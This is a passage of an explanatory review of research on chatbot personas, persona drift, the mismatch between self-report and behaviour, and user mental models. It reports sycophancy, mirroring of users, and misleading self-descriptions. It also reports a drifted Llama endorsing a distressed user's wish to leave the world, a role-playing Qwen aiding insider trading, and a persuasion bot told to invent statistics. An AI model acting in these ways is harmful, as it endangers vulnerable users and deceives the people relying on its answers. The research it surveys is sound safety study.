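The persona selection account is most useful when a user asks a new question in an ordinary conversation. If the Assistant has been careful about medicines before, the user can expect it to be careful about a medicine they have never mentioned, as they would with a person. The superposition account is more useful once role-play has begun. It predicts that the reply will depend on everything in the conversation, that regenerating the reply may produce a different one, and that clearly stating that the story is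 over will make the Assistant's usual answer more likely.

The two accounts are compatible if training has made the Assistant the most likely character but not the only one. The user with the sore back can then start from what they know about the default assistant, and trust that knowledge less the longer the ship's doctor has been talking.

Many people would think of the chatbot as an actor, which is simpler and gets the main point right, since an actor's lines are poor evidence of the actor's own views. But a human actor has a life outside the play, as do people in other roles. Clark once telephoned a hotel in Long Beach, California, and the woman who answered was in South Dakota, close to where he grew up. They chatted about it before she returned to her official duties. When a chatbot stops playing the ship's doctor, it goes back to being the assistant, which is another part. Users may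 imagine a life for it outside these parts. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024) discusses what people imagine artificial companions are doing when nobody is looking at them.

An actor also knows when the play has ended. In a chat, the doctor's lines stay in the text that the network continues, and nothing marks the end of the role unless somebody types it. A stage dagger cannot hurt anyone, but some chatbots can act outside the chat. Shanahan (2024) notes in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* that when a chatbot plays an assistant who sends emails and buys things, the emails and purchases are real. In such cases there is little difference between playing the part and doing the job.

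Comparing the model to an actor can also make users too dismissive of what a character says. An actor who plays a doctor probably knows no more medicine than the audience does, but a ship's doctor played by the model draws on the same network as the default assistant, and so on the same medical knowledge. His warning about a medical risk can therefore deserve attention even though he gives it in character.

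## What stays constant when a language model plays a role

Users can learn to predict a language model across roles only if some of its behavior stays the same. A model playing a ship's doctor has the same medical knowledge as the default assistant, but the two may have little else in common. They may differ in how cautious or honest they are, or in how readily they agree with the user. Researchers have looked for traits that persist across roles by testing how consistent language models are, but have used "consistent" to mean several different things.

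### Four kinds of consistency

| Consistency | Example of a failure | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| With the given persona | The user asks for a gruff ship's doctor and gets a gentle one | Assign a persona, collect replies to many tasks, and rate whether the persona shows in them |
| Within a conversation | The doctor describes twenty years at sea, then says this is his first voyage | Ask follow-up questions and look for contradictions, or repeat a question later on |
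| Between conversations | The doctor is 40 on Monday and 60 on Tuesday | Ask the same questions in a fresh conversation |
| Between self-description and behaviour | The chatbot calls itself cautious, then recommends a double dose | Give it a questionnaire, then a task that should show the same trait |

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a chatbot could play a convincingly gruff doctor every evening but give him a new life story each time. None of the four compares different personas on one model, as Brennan and Cheong did when their sceptic and their earnest character gave much the same advice. That comparison would help the user with the sore back most, but it has the least evidence.

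### Keeping to a requested persona

Early tests used small talk. For PersonaChat, a dataset released in 2018, Zhang and colleagues gave pairs of crowdworkers short profiles covering topics such as hobbies and pets, and had them get to know each other in character. Other researchers then trained and tested chatbots on these conversations, and built programs that detect when two statements contradict each other. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are now too easy. When each question stands alone, a model can look up the answer in its profile without having to reason from what it said earlier.

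Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, used a wider range of tasks. They gave five models personas based on happiness, occupation, personality or politics, then had them fill in surveys, write essays and social media posts, and chat. They scored the surveys with the surveys' own keys and had GPT-4o label everything else, for example as "happy" or "sad". Their measure of consistency is entropy, which shows how scattered the labels are:

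entropy = −Σ P(label) × log P(label) ÷ log(number of possible labels)

If all ten replies from a happy persona sound happy, the entropy is 0. If nine do, it is 0.47, and if only five do, it is 1. These are the scores of two of the larger models on the trait each persona was supposed to show:

| Persona assigned | Qwen-2.5 32B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Occupation | 0.21 | 0.23 |
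| Personality | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Political stance | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Political personas scored worst partly because the researchers counted neutral replies as inconsistent, and a question about favourite music gives a model little chance to show its politics. Among the personality traits, the models had the most trouble sustaining unattractive ones, such as antagonism or carelessness. A model playing a savage editor may therefore slip out of character more often than one playing a kind editor.

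Low entropy does not mean that the model did what it was told. A model that was told to be antagonistic but was agreeable every time would also score 0, so Reusens and colleagues checked separately which trait each persona showed.

Models also showed traits that their assigned personas didn't specify. When Llama-3.3 70B was given only an occupation, its apparent happiness was almost perfectly consistent, with an entropy of 0.05. Reusens and colleagues attribute such effects to stereotypes and the models' defaults. If a model playing a ship's doctor is cheerful without being asked, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will be cheerful in other roles.

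### Fifty questions and a fresh start

Kim and colleagues borrowed their method from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Their program asks a character ten basic questions, such as its birth year, job and whether it has children, then forty more that build on its answers. A character who claims to be a professor might have to give the code of a course he taught, and the program then searches the web to check that the course exists. Finally, the program repeats the basic questions.

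The team tested 63 people and eight groups of ten artificial characters. They scored consistency within a conversation by combining how often answers avoided contradicting earlier ones with how often they actually addressed the question. Without the second measure, a character that always replied "I'd rather not say" would get a perfect score. The team also asked the artificial characters the basic questions again in a new session.

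| Group | Free of contradiction | Gave a real answer | Combined | Same answers in a fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | – |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

DeepPersona, a system that generates detailed profiles, contradicted itself less often than the humans did but avoided far more questions. Character.ai's characters answered readily but contradicted themselves more. In a new session, only about 55% of their answers to the basic questions matched their earlier answers, compared with 92% for DeepPersona.

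Facts about the Character.ai characters changed even though the characters were real public figures whose ages and families are on Wikipedia. These facts were already specified, unlike the unchosen object in the game of twenty questions. Randomness in how the software picks words does not fully explain the changes. When Kim and colleagues removed this randomness for the other seven groups and shuffled the questions, some groups became more consistent and others less.

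Kim and colleagues scored only the facts a character asserted. They left out manner and personality because real people vary in these without contradicting themselves. A user who correctly expects a Character.ai character to be sarcastic next week could therefore still be wrong to expect it to have the same number of children.

### How conversations change a persona

Persona drift occurs when a model gradually departs from its assigned persona without being asked to. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" and an instruction to be joyful. At each round they swapped in a test question, such as what a tourist does in London, and a program checked whether the answer was in French. Averaged over 200 conversations,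 LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction noticeably less within eight rounds and began to follow its partner's instead.

Li and colleagues hypothesized that a process they called attention decay causes drift. When a network produces a token, it gives different weights to different parts of the earlier text. The share of weight on the system prompt stayed almost level during a reply but fell with each new turn. This shows that decay and drift occur together, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other.

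Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews more recent studies in which models followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer, and eventually went back to their default behaviour. Researchers can also measure drift in personas less rigid than "speak French". *SPASM* (2026) compares a character's answers to questions, such as what motivates it at this stage of life, before and during a conversation. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the later answers are from the first.

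The default assistant can drift as well. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied real programming sessions, some of them thousands of steps long. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so the test could not affect the session. A model that normally denied having preferences might now say "Python" when asked for its favourite programming language. Another model rated each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant), and the researchers compared it with a reply given after filler text of the same length.

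In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after real work than after filler. The drop appeared early and did not grow steadily. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real work in general, not the history of a particular project. Models varied widely, even those from the same company. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

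Across all 57 sessions, five rating models disagreed about whether the average reply had become more or less like the default assistant, though they largely agreed about which models drifted most. The models gave stable answers throughout when asked what they were. A drifted assistant would still tell a user that it was an AI, so the user could learn little from that answer about whether its manner had changed. A short reminder that it was an AI assistant without preferences restored the usual manner in nearly all the models.

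### Taking after the user

A chatbot's personality may also shift toward that of the person it is talking to. Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025), in *Chameleon LLMs*, ran 1,000 simulated conversations with each of seven chatbots. GPT-4o mini played the user, with one of 100 exaggerated personalities such as "Chronically Cynical", in situations such as a refund request. The chatbot had a helper's role and no instructions about personality. Both models filled in a 50-item personality questionnaire before and after the conversation, in which each sent ten messages.

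The chatbots' personality scores tended to move towards their users'. Averaged across models, the correlation between a user's score on a trait and the change in the chatbot's score was 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.34 for conscientiousness and 0.31 for extraversion. Chatbots also tended to become more agreeable with emotionally unstable users (a correlation of −0.30 with stability), which is not imitation. Most of the change came in the first few exchanges. Telling GPT-4o mini to resist the user's influence made no significant difference.

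Real users are less extreme than simulated ones. Xing and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 600 real conversations, had it answer the questionnaire as though it had taken part in them, and had it estimate the users' personalities. The scores varied less than in the simulations, but most of the pattern remained.

If this carries over to behaviour, two people using the same chatbot could form different impressions of it, each accurate for their own conversations. A cheerful user would find it cheerful, and might wrongly expect a gloomy friend to find it cheerful too. The transcripts give some support for this, since the chatbot told one relentlessly optimistic user "I love your energy!" But the main evidence comes from questionnaires, and a model's answers may predict its behaviour poorly.

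### What models report and what they do

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chatbots personality questionnaires, then tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (going along with the user's opinion). About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction found in humans, when chance would give 50%. When told to be agreeable, the models described themselves as far more agreeable but became no more sycophantic.

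General traits only weakly predict particular acts in humans too, so this may have been an unfair test. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers also asked about the exact behaviour they were going to test, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 across three of the tasks, which is within the usual range for humans. General personality scores still predicted almost nothing.

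A model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so some of this agreement may come from the model matching those answers. Kocielnik and colleagues ruled this out by starting a new conversation for the task. The agreement held for honesty and implicit bias but collapsed for sycophancy. The behaviour itself showed a similar pattern across conversations, with implicit bias nearly identical, honesty partly consistent, and sycophancy not consistent at all. The researchers suggest that training fixes some behaviours, while the conversation determines others.

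When models expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, they tended to give more stereotyped answers.

Another possible objection is that human questionnaires cover the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about habits that chatbots are known for, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The 25 models described themselves very consistently when they answered each item 30 times. Contreras then collected the models' replies to everyday requests and had 151 people and three other language models rate those replies.

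The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched people's ratings of them, with an average correlation of 0.09. The closest match was for wordiness, at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Human and machine raters agreed much better, at 0.51. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly, even in scenarios written to match the questionnaire's statements.

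The evidence for stable traits is mixed. Models do seem to differ in ways that outside observers can recognise, such as how cautious they are. They also describe themselves consistently, but these descriptions mostly don't reflect those traits. A user who asks a chatbot what it is like could get the same answer for months and so form a stable but inaccurate picture of it.

Psychologists distinguish between what people report about themselves, what observers say about them and what they do. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. An ordinary user is an observer and, on this evidence, would do better to trust a record of the chatbot's past replies than its description of its own character.

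### The agent called Paul

A language model can also stop playing a persona that is still present in the conversation. In February 2026, an automated assistant called Paul was running on Claude Opus 4.5 and stayed on between conversations. It talked to its user on the messaging service Discord and received regular automatic "heartbeat" messages that prompted it to check for anything needing attention. One day it answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and saying that it could not message the user on Discord. The user pointed out that they were reading its messages there, and the next reply sounded like Paul again.

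Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the loss of Paul's persona to the surrounding software, which put the persona in the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. Resumed sessions still included the earlier conversation and plenty of information about Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats had worn the persona away, but the failure never occurred in 46 attempts to reproduce it this way, including a replay of the original conversation.

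Fraile Navarro then varied the two things separately:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Persona in the system prompt on every turn, then heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Persona only on the first turn, then heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
| Persona only on the first turn, then an exchange with a human that was rich in Paul's persona | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
| Persona put back before the test greeting | 10 of 10 recovered |

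A single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, and additional heartbeats did not make it more likely. Without the system prompt, the conversation could evidently sustain the persona for a while, but only if it included material the model could use to stay in character.

Correcting the agent, as the original user had done, restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 failed sessions. But normal conversation was a poor sign that the agent had resumed the Paul persona. When Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the persona in their system prompt. The others generally identified themselves as Claude, and some described Paul as the name of a bot. In another version, where the test greeting did not mention Paul's name, none of the ten agents said anything odd, but all said they were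 Claude when asked directly.

These figures come from one model in one software setup. The scoring of the identity answers changed after raters disagreed, though the original scoring gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17). The experiments do not show that users would have received different advice. An answer to "who am I talking to?" is also a self-report, and may predict later behaviour no better than a questionnaire does. But if Paul's system prompt had contained, for example, a rule against discussing the user's health in a shared channel, the user could have read the whole conversation without finding out that the rule was gone.

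### Finding a persona inside the network

Researchers with access to a network can look for a persona without relying on the network's written output. As a network produces each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called *activations*. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find character traits in these numbers, which they called *persona vectors*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

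Researchers find a persona vector for sycophancy by averaging a model's activations over sycophantic replies, averaging them over other replies, and subtracting the second average from the first. Suppose a toy network has only two activations, which average (5, 2) in sycophantic replies and (1, 2) in the rest. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first activation tracks sycophancy. Researchers can then check where a new reply's activations fall along this vector. They can also add or subtract some of the vector while the model is writing, which makes the reply more or less sycophantic.

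Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended this from traits to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*, and so found the assistant direction that Marks and colleagues discuss. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles while answering the same questions, and averaged the activations for each role. The biggest difference between roles was nearly the same in all three models, with the default assistant near one end and characters such as a ghost and a bard at the other. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the default assistant. A model's position on it roughly indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

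Lu's team then took this measurement during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about whether the model was conscious, moved them away from it.

The user's latest message was the best predictor of the model's position. It accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This is mildly encouraging for the user asking about ibuprofen, since a plain practical question is the kind that moves a model back towards the assistant. But this may take more than one question. In one test, Qwen began by playing an information broker who helped with insider trading. Several requests for ordinary explanations brought it back into the assistant's range,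 but it still refused the next unethical request only half the time.

Distance from the assistant end made harmful replies more likely but did not determine them. Lu and colleagues had the models play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. The correlation between a model's position in the first turn and its rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

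To correct drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call *activation capping*:

new activations = old activations + direction × max(minimum − position, 0)

If the minimum is 5, the formula raises a reply at 3 to 5 and leaves a reply at 7 unchanged. Applying this capping to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to exploit personas, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, maths, following instructions and emotional intelligence. In a simulated conversation with a user in distress, the ordinary Llama model drifted until it endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

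Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to the assistant, while Ding and colleagues found that it made them drift. These results seem to conflict, and the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies included Qwen 3 32B, which drifted in all 57 of Ding and colleagues' sessions. However, the conversations differed greatly in length, and the two teams may also have measured different things, since a model could start naming favourite programming languages while remaining a helpful assistant. When Ding and colleagues adjusted a model's activations along one such direction, its usual manner did not return.

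The Assistant Axis is a regularity inside the network, but Lu and colleagues note that a single linear direction probably misses part of what makes up a persona. They also used language models to simulate the users, and the three models they studied were much less capable than the best ones.

### Regularities a user could observe

A chatbot's user can observe its habits across many ordinary replies, such as how long its answers are and how readily it adds a warning. People who rated chatbots' replies saw moderately stable differences in these habits, so a regular user could probably learn them too. But the user would have to learn them from the default assistant, because a role can change all of them.

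Users could also learn which facts about a character last by asking about them again in a new conversation. A user who describes a ship's doctor named Hargreaves who hates the sea can expect those details to hold better than anything the model made up along the way, as long as the description is still part of the conversation.

Mirroring is harder to spot because each user mostly sees how the chatbot responds to one person. A user who suspects it could ask the same question in two new conversations, once anxiously and once neutrally. If the anxious version gets a more reassuring answer about the ibuprofen, at least some of the reassurance was a response to the user's worry rather than the medical facts.

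The hardest thing for users to judge is whether a role is still affecting the answers just by reading them. The most informative test is to ask the same question several times after the role-play and several times in fresh conversations, then compare what the answers contain, but few people would do this for a question about a painkiller. If the warning about blood pressure appears in every fresh conversation but only sometimes after the model has played the ship's doctor, the role is probably still having an effect.

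## What users believe about the mind behind the chat

Most users rely on what they already believe about chatbots instead of running tests. They may think that chatbots are clever but feel nothing, that a polite one means well, or that one good at one subject will be good at the next. They use these beliefs to interpret whatever the conversation leaves unclear, including a change of voice.

### Good manners towards computers

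In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University had people work with a computer that behaved socially and then evaluate it. According to The Next Web (2021), some people gave their feedback using the same computer and others using a second computer across the room. Those who used the second computer were far more critical, as if the others had wanted to spare the first computer's feelings.

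Later experiments produced similar results. According to *Talking body* (2024), people preferred computers that flattered them, and thought better of a computer when researchers told them it was their teammate. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* (2017) reports that people liked a computer more when it praised other computers than when it praised itself.

In their "computers are social actors" account, Nass and Reeves argue that people have practised social rules so often that they apply them to computers without thinking. A few cues, such as the use of language, are enough to trigger this. People don't need to believe that the computer has feelings, and Nass's participants denied that they would ever be polite to one.

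The main criticism of the politeness effect is that it may have depended on novelty. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the original experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* and found no sign of politeness. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for writing documents and email, so a computer that behaved socially was new to them.

If Heyselaar is right, users may stop treating chatbots like people as they get used to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the effect should still apply to language models because they are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. Other researchers think people gradually learn separate rules for machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes this as replacing human-human scripts with "human-media"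 ones. For example, a regular user may feel comfortable asking a chatbot for the same paragraph six times, even though this would be rude to a colleague. In *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, a human-sounding style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, apply the theory to 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates donated. Apologies from ChatGPT were a better predictor of whether a student would return the following week than any kind of completed task. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students respond to these apologies as they would to a person's. Students who correct ChatGPT, and so receive more apologies, may also have been more committed to using it in the first place.

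The theory is better at explaining how people behave towards a chatbot than what they expect from it. A user who thanks the savage editor may predict its next reply in the same way as one who doesn't.

### Why people see a person

In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain when people anthropomorphise. *Elicited agent knowledge* is what comes to mind when someone tries to understand an unfamiliar thing. People know human minds best, so they start from those and correct the result if they know something better. *Effectance motivation* is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, and *sociality motivation* is the wish for company. In 2008 the team found that lonelier people attributed more of a mind to gadgets.

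Effectance motivation, the drive to understand and predict one's surroundings, is especially relevant to a chatbot that keeps changing character. In 2010 Waytz, Epley and others reported that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. In another of their experiments, thinking of something in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. Users puzzled by a chatbot's changes of character might therefore decide it is moody and feel, wrongly, that they can predict it better.

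Critics of the theory doubt that anthropomorphism begins with a belief. The psychologist Gabriella Airenti argued in 2018 that it comes from interaction, when people treat a thing as a partner in dialogue. A driver whose car won't start can plead with it without having any view about whether it can hear.

People also attribute some parts of a human mind to chatbots but not others. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and 12 for experiences such as fear and happiness. When asked about conscious experience, 43% gave the lowest possible rating. Epley's theory can accommodate this if people correct more for feelings than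 for intelligence, but it doesn't predict which human traits they will still attribute to chatbots.

Regular users also describe chatbots as having a mixture of human-like and machine-like qualities. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, collected diaries from 24 people who often used chatbots for emotional support, then interviewed them. In the interviews, 22 described a mental model that combined both kinds of qualities. One compared talking to a chatbot with talking to a friend they couldn't see, and another called it "Google but times 100". Some thought that different chatbots, or versions of the same one, had different personalities.

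A participant whom the researchers call April said that a chatbot cannot form opinions about its users, but also that it wants to tell them what they want to hear. These remarks are compatible if "wants" is only a convenient way to predict that the chatbot will flatter users.

### Impressions from a few lines of prompt

A company can give users a definite impression of a chatbot by changing its system prompt. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to create eight versions of a chatbot called Alex, which all asked for donations to the same fictional wildlife charity. The prompt made Alex optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The researchers even specified pronouns, instructing authoritative versions to say "we" and avoid "I", and submissive versions to do the opposite.

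To check whether the traits came across, the team had 193 people chat with one version for three minutes and then identify them. A separate group of 360 people chatted with Alex for the same length of time, decided how much of an imaginary €10 to donate, and rated the chatbot:

| Trait in the prompt | People who identified it | Effect on trust | Effect on competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic or pessimistic | 88.6% | 0.22 points lower if pessimistic | 0.37 points lower if pessimistic |
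| Rational or emotional | 73.6% | None found | 0.36 points higher if rational |
| Authoritative or submissive | 59.1% | None found | None found |

These effects are small. The three traits together explained less than 2% of the variation in trust and about 6% of the variation in perceived competence. Genç and colleagues found no significant differences among the eight versions in trust, in empathy for the cause or in donations. People gave slightly more to the pessimistic versions, which they trusted less, but this result was borderline significant.

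Some traits made others harder to recognise. Only about a quarter of people who met an optimistic, submissive Alex recognised it as submissive, and fewer than half of those who met a pessimistic, rational Alex recognised it as rational. The researchers suggest that cheerfulness sounds confident and gloom sounds emotional. Users may therefore form an overall impression of a persona instead of noticing each trait separately.

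Most people were right about the attitude Alex expressed, which would have helped them predict the tone of its next message. Their ratings of competence are harder to justify. They rated the rational versions as more competent, and those versions used more numbers, but the statistics were invented because the prompt told every version to make up realistic data or stories.

### What people hear beforehand

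Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, gave people different descriptions of the same chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about them, another that it would try to deceive them, and the rest that it had no motives. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA.

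In the group that expected a caring chatbot, 88% believed it was caring, and 79% of the neutral group believed it had no motives. Reports differ on the third group. MIT News reports that 44% believed the chatbot was manipulative, while Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that 24% saw it as malicious. By either figure, most of the group rejected the unflattering description. Liu thinks the warning may have prompted them to form their own opinion.

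The descriptions also affected the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn. When people thought it was manipulative, both sides became more negative. These effects grew as the conversation went on, and the descriptions influenced people who talked to the GPT-3 chatbot more than those who talked to ELIZA.

This feedback makes a first impression hard to correct, because the user helps produce the evidence for it. In the earlier example, a warm reply to a neutral greeting raised the probability that a chatbot was warm from 0.5 to 0.73. Suppose instead that the user expects warmth and opens with a friendly message. A warm chatbot might now reply warmly 90% of the time and one that isn't warm 70% of the time. The same reply should then raise the probability only to 0.56, but a user who overlooks the effect of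 their own friendliness will become more confident than that.

As with the chatbots whose personality scores moved towards their users', the resulting picture may be accurate only for that user's own conversations.

### Whether a better description would help

If descriptions influence users this much, companies could try giving them a more accurate one. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines, by explaining how they generate text; as tools, by explaining what they are good for; or as companions with intentions. A fourth group saw no video.

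In November 2024, 470 people rated on a seven-point scale how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had watched a video presenting the models as companions gave higher ratings than the rest for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physical ones, such as feeling tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out the capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were drawing conclusions that went beyond its content.

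The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings much, but people who saw them were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. People who saw any video were also more confident in their ratings of its mental capacities than people who saw none. A short explanation can evidently make users more confident in their mental model, whether or not it is more accurate.

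A second experiment, run in August 2025, asked 604 new participants to answer eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer said people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said diving there was completely banned. Chen and colleagues measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

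Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the choice of video made no significant difference overall. They agreed with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its self-contradictory ones. Those who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57% of the self-contradictory answers.

This modestly supports telling users that they are talking to a machine. Being told seems to have helped people act on contradictions visible on the screen, though they still went along with them more than half the time. It did not protect them from consistent mistakes. The same group agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers, half of which were wrong. If a chatbot playing a ship's doctor says without hesitation that another ibuprofen will do no harm, it has not contradicted itself, so a reminder that it is software may not make the user more careful.

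Chen and colleagues also measured only the immediate effect of one video on answers to low-stakes questions. Using Theta weakened some of the effect. People who had seen the companion video rated a language model's cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they had not yet used Theta, and at 5.41 if they had. What a user sees during a conversation, including any persona that presents itself as a friend, could similarly weaken the effect of a description given at the start.

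### Feelings, intelligence and advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people's willingness to take a chatbot's advice depends on what kind of mind they think it has. Their 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken an earlier test.

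Colombatto and colleagues found that participants who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often. Those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, took its advice slightly less often. The study also found strong evidence against the idea that people who believed ChatGPT was conscious would follow its advice more often.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more willing to act on it. Someone who calls a companion app trustworthy may therefore not mean that they would rely on its facts.

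These opposite relationships might help explain why the companion video in Chen and colleagues' study did not change how much people relied on Theta overall. The video made language models seem both more intelligent and more emotional, and the effects could have cancelled out. But Colombatto and colleagues did not vary people's beliefs, so the direction of cause is uncertain. People may call ChatGPT intelligent because they have often found its advice useful.

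If perceived intelligence makes people accept advice, a persona that sounds knowledgeable is riskier than one that sounds emotional. The savage editor and the ship's doctor would have more influence over the user with the sore back than a tearful poet. Accepting more advice does not necessarily lead to better decisions. The advice in the experiment was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers, and the chance to revise those answers did not significantly improve their scores.

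### Explaining strange replies

In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) interviewed 20 people after they had used ChatGPT 3.5 and received replies that made no sense. People who had a background in computer science or already used language models regularly thought the replies were errors, while novices thought the model was acting of its own accord.

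The strange replies abruptly changed how participants saw ChatGPT, from soothing and polite to either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to people. This fits Epley's idea that unpredictability encourages people to look for a mind, but the study is too small to establish the cause.

A user who sees a strange reply as an error expects the next one to be normal and can simply ask again, while a user who sees it as a hostile act may expect more hostility and look for it in ordinary replies. Treating the reply as an error works better for gibberish, but it can also mislead. If a chatbot answers a question about tablets in the voice of a sea captain, a user who attributes this to a passing fault may not realise that the earlier role-play caused it and could affect the next answer too.

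ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and users of current models would rarely see complete nonsense. A sudden change of character is less surprising than gibberish because the new voice is still coherent. The novices Rapp and colleagues studied might have found such a change less alarming, and perhaps easier to mistake for something the chatbot had decided to do.

### Four ideas about memory

Users also disagree about what a chatbot remembers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. This feature picks out information from a user's past conversations, stores it and supplies it to the model in later ones. The interviews revealed four views, each of which implies something different about a new chat:

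| What the user thinks memory is | What the user would expect in a new chat |
|---|---|
| A temporary store for one conversation | Nothing carries over |
| An addition to the model's training data | The model has learned it, and other people might see it |
| A summary or selection that the system makes | Some details carry over |
| The user doesn't know | No firm expectation |

The idea that the feature summarizes or selects information is closest to how it works. One participant described a system that extracts the points it needs and puts them in a separate memory. Another said, "I don't know how it works", and even a participant who did AI research had never used the feature.

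Some people who thought memory was temporary opened a new chat when the model got stuck on a bad instruction. The habit is useful even if the belief behind it is wrong, much like pressing CLEAR on a calculator that doesn't need it. But it could fail in the ibuprofen example if the product has stored the user's liking for the ship's doctor and brings it into the new chat, and a user who is sure that nothing carries over has no reason to check for this.

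By comparison, a user who admits to not knowing how the chatbot's memory works has no stable model of it, but may be better off. They might check the settings, or tell the chatbot in the new conversation that the question is not part of a story. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether unsure users behaved more carefully, and uncertainty could just as easily lead someone to ignore the matter.

### From one answer to the next

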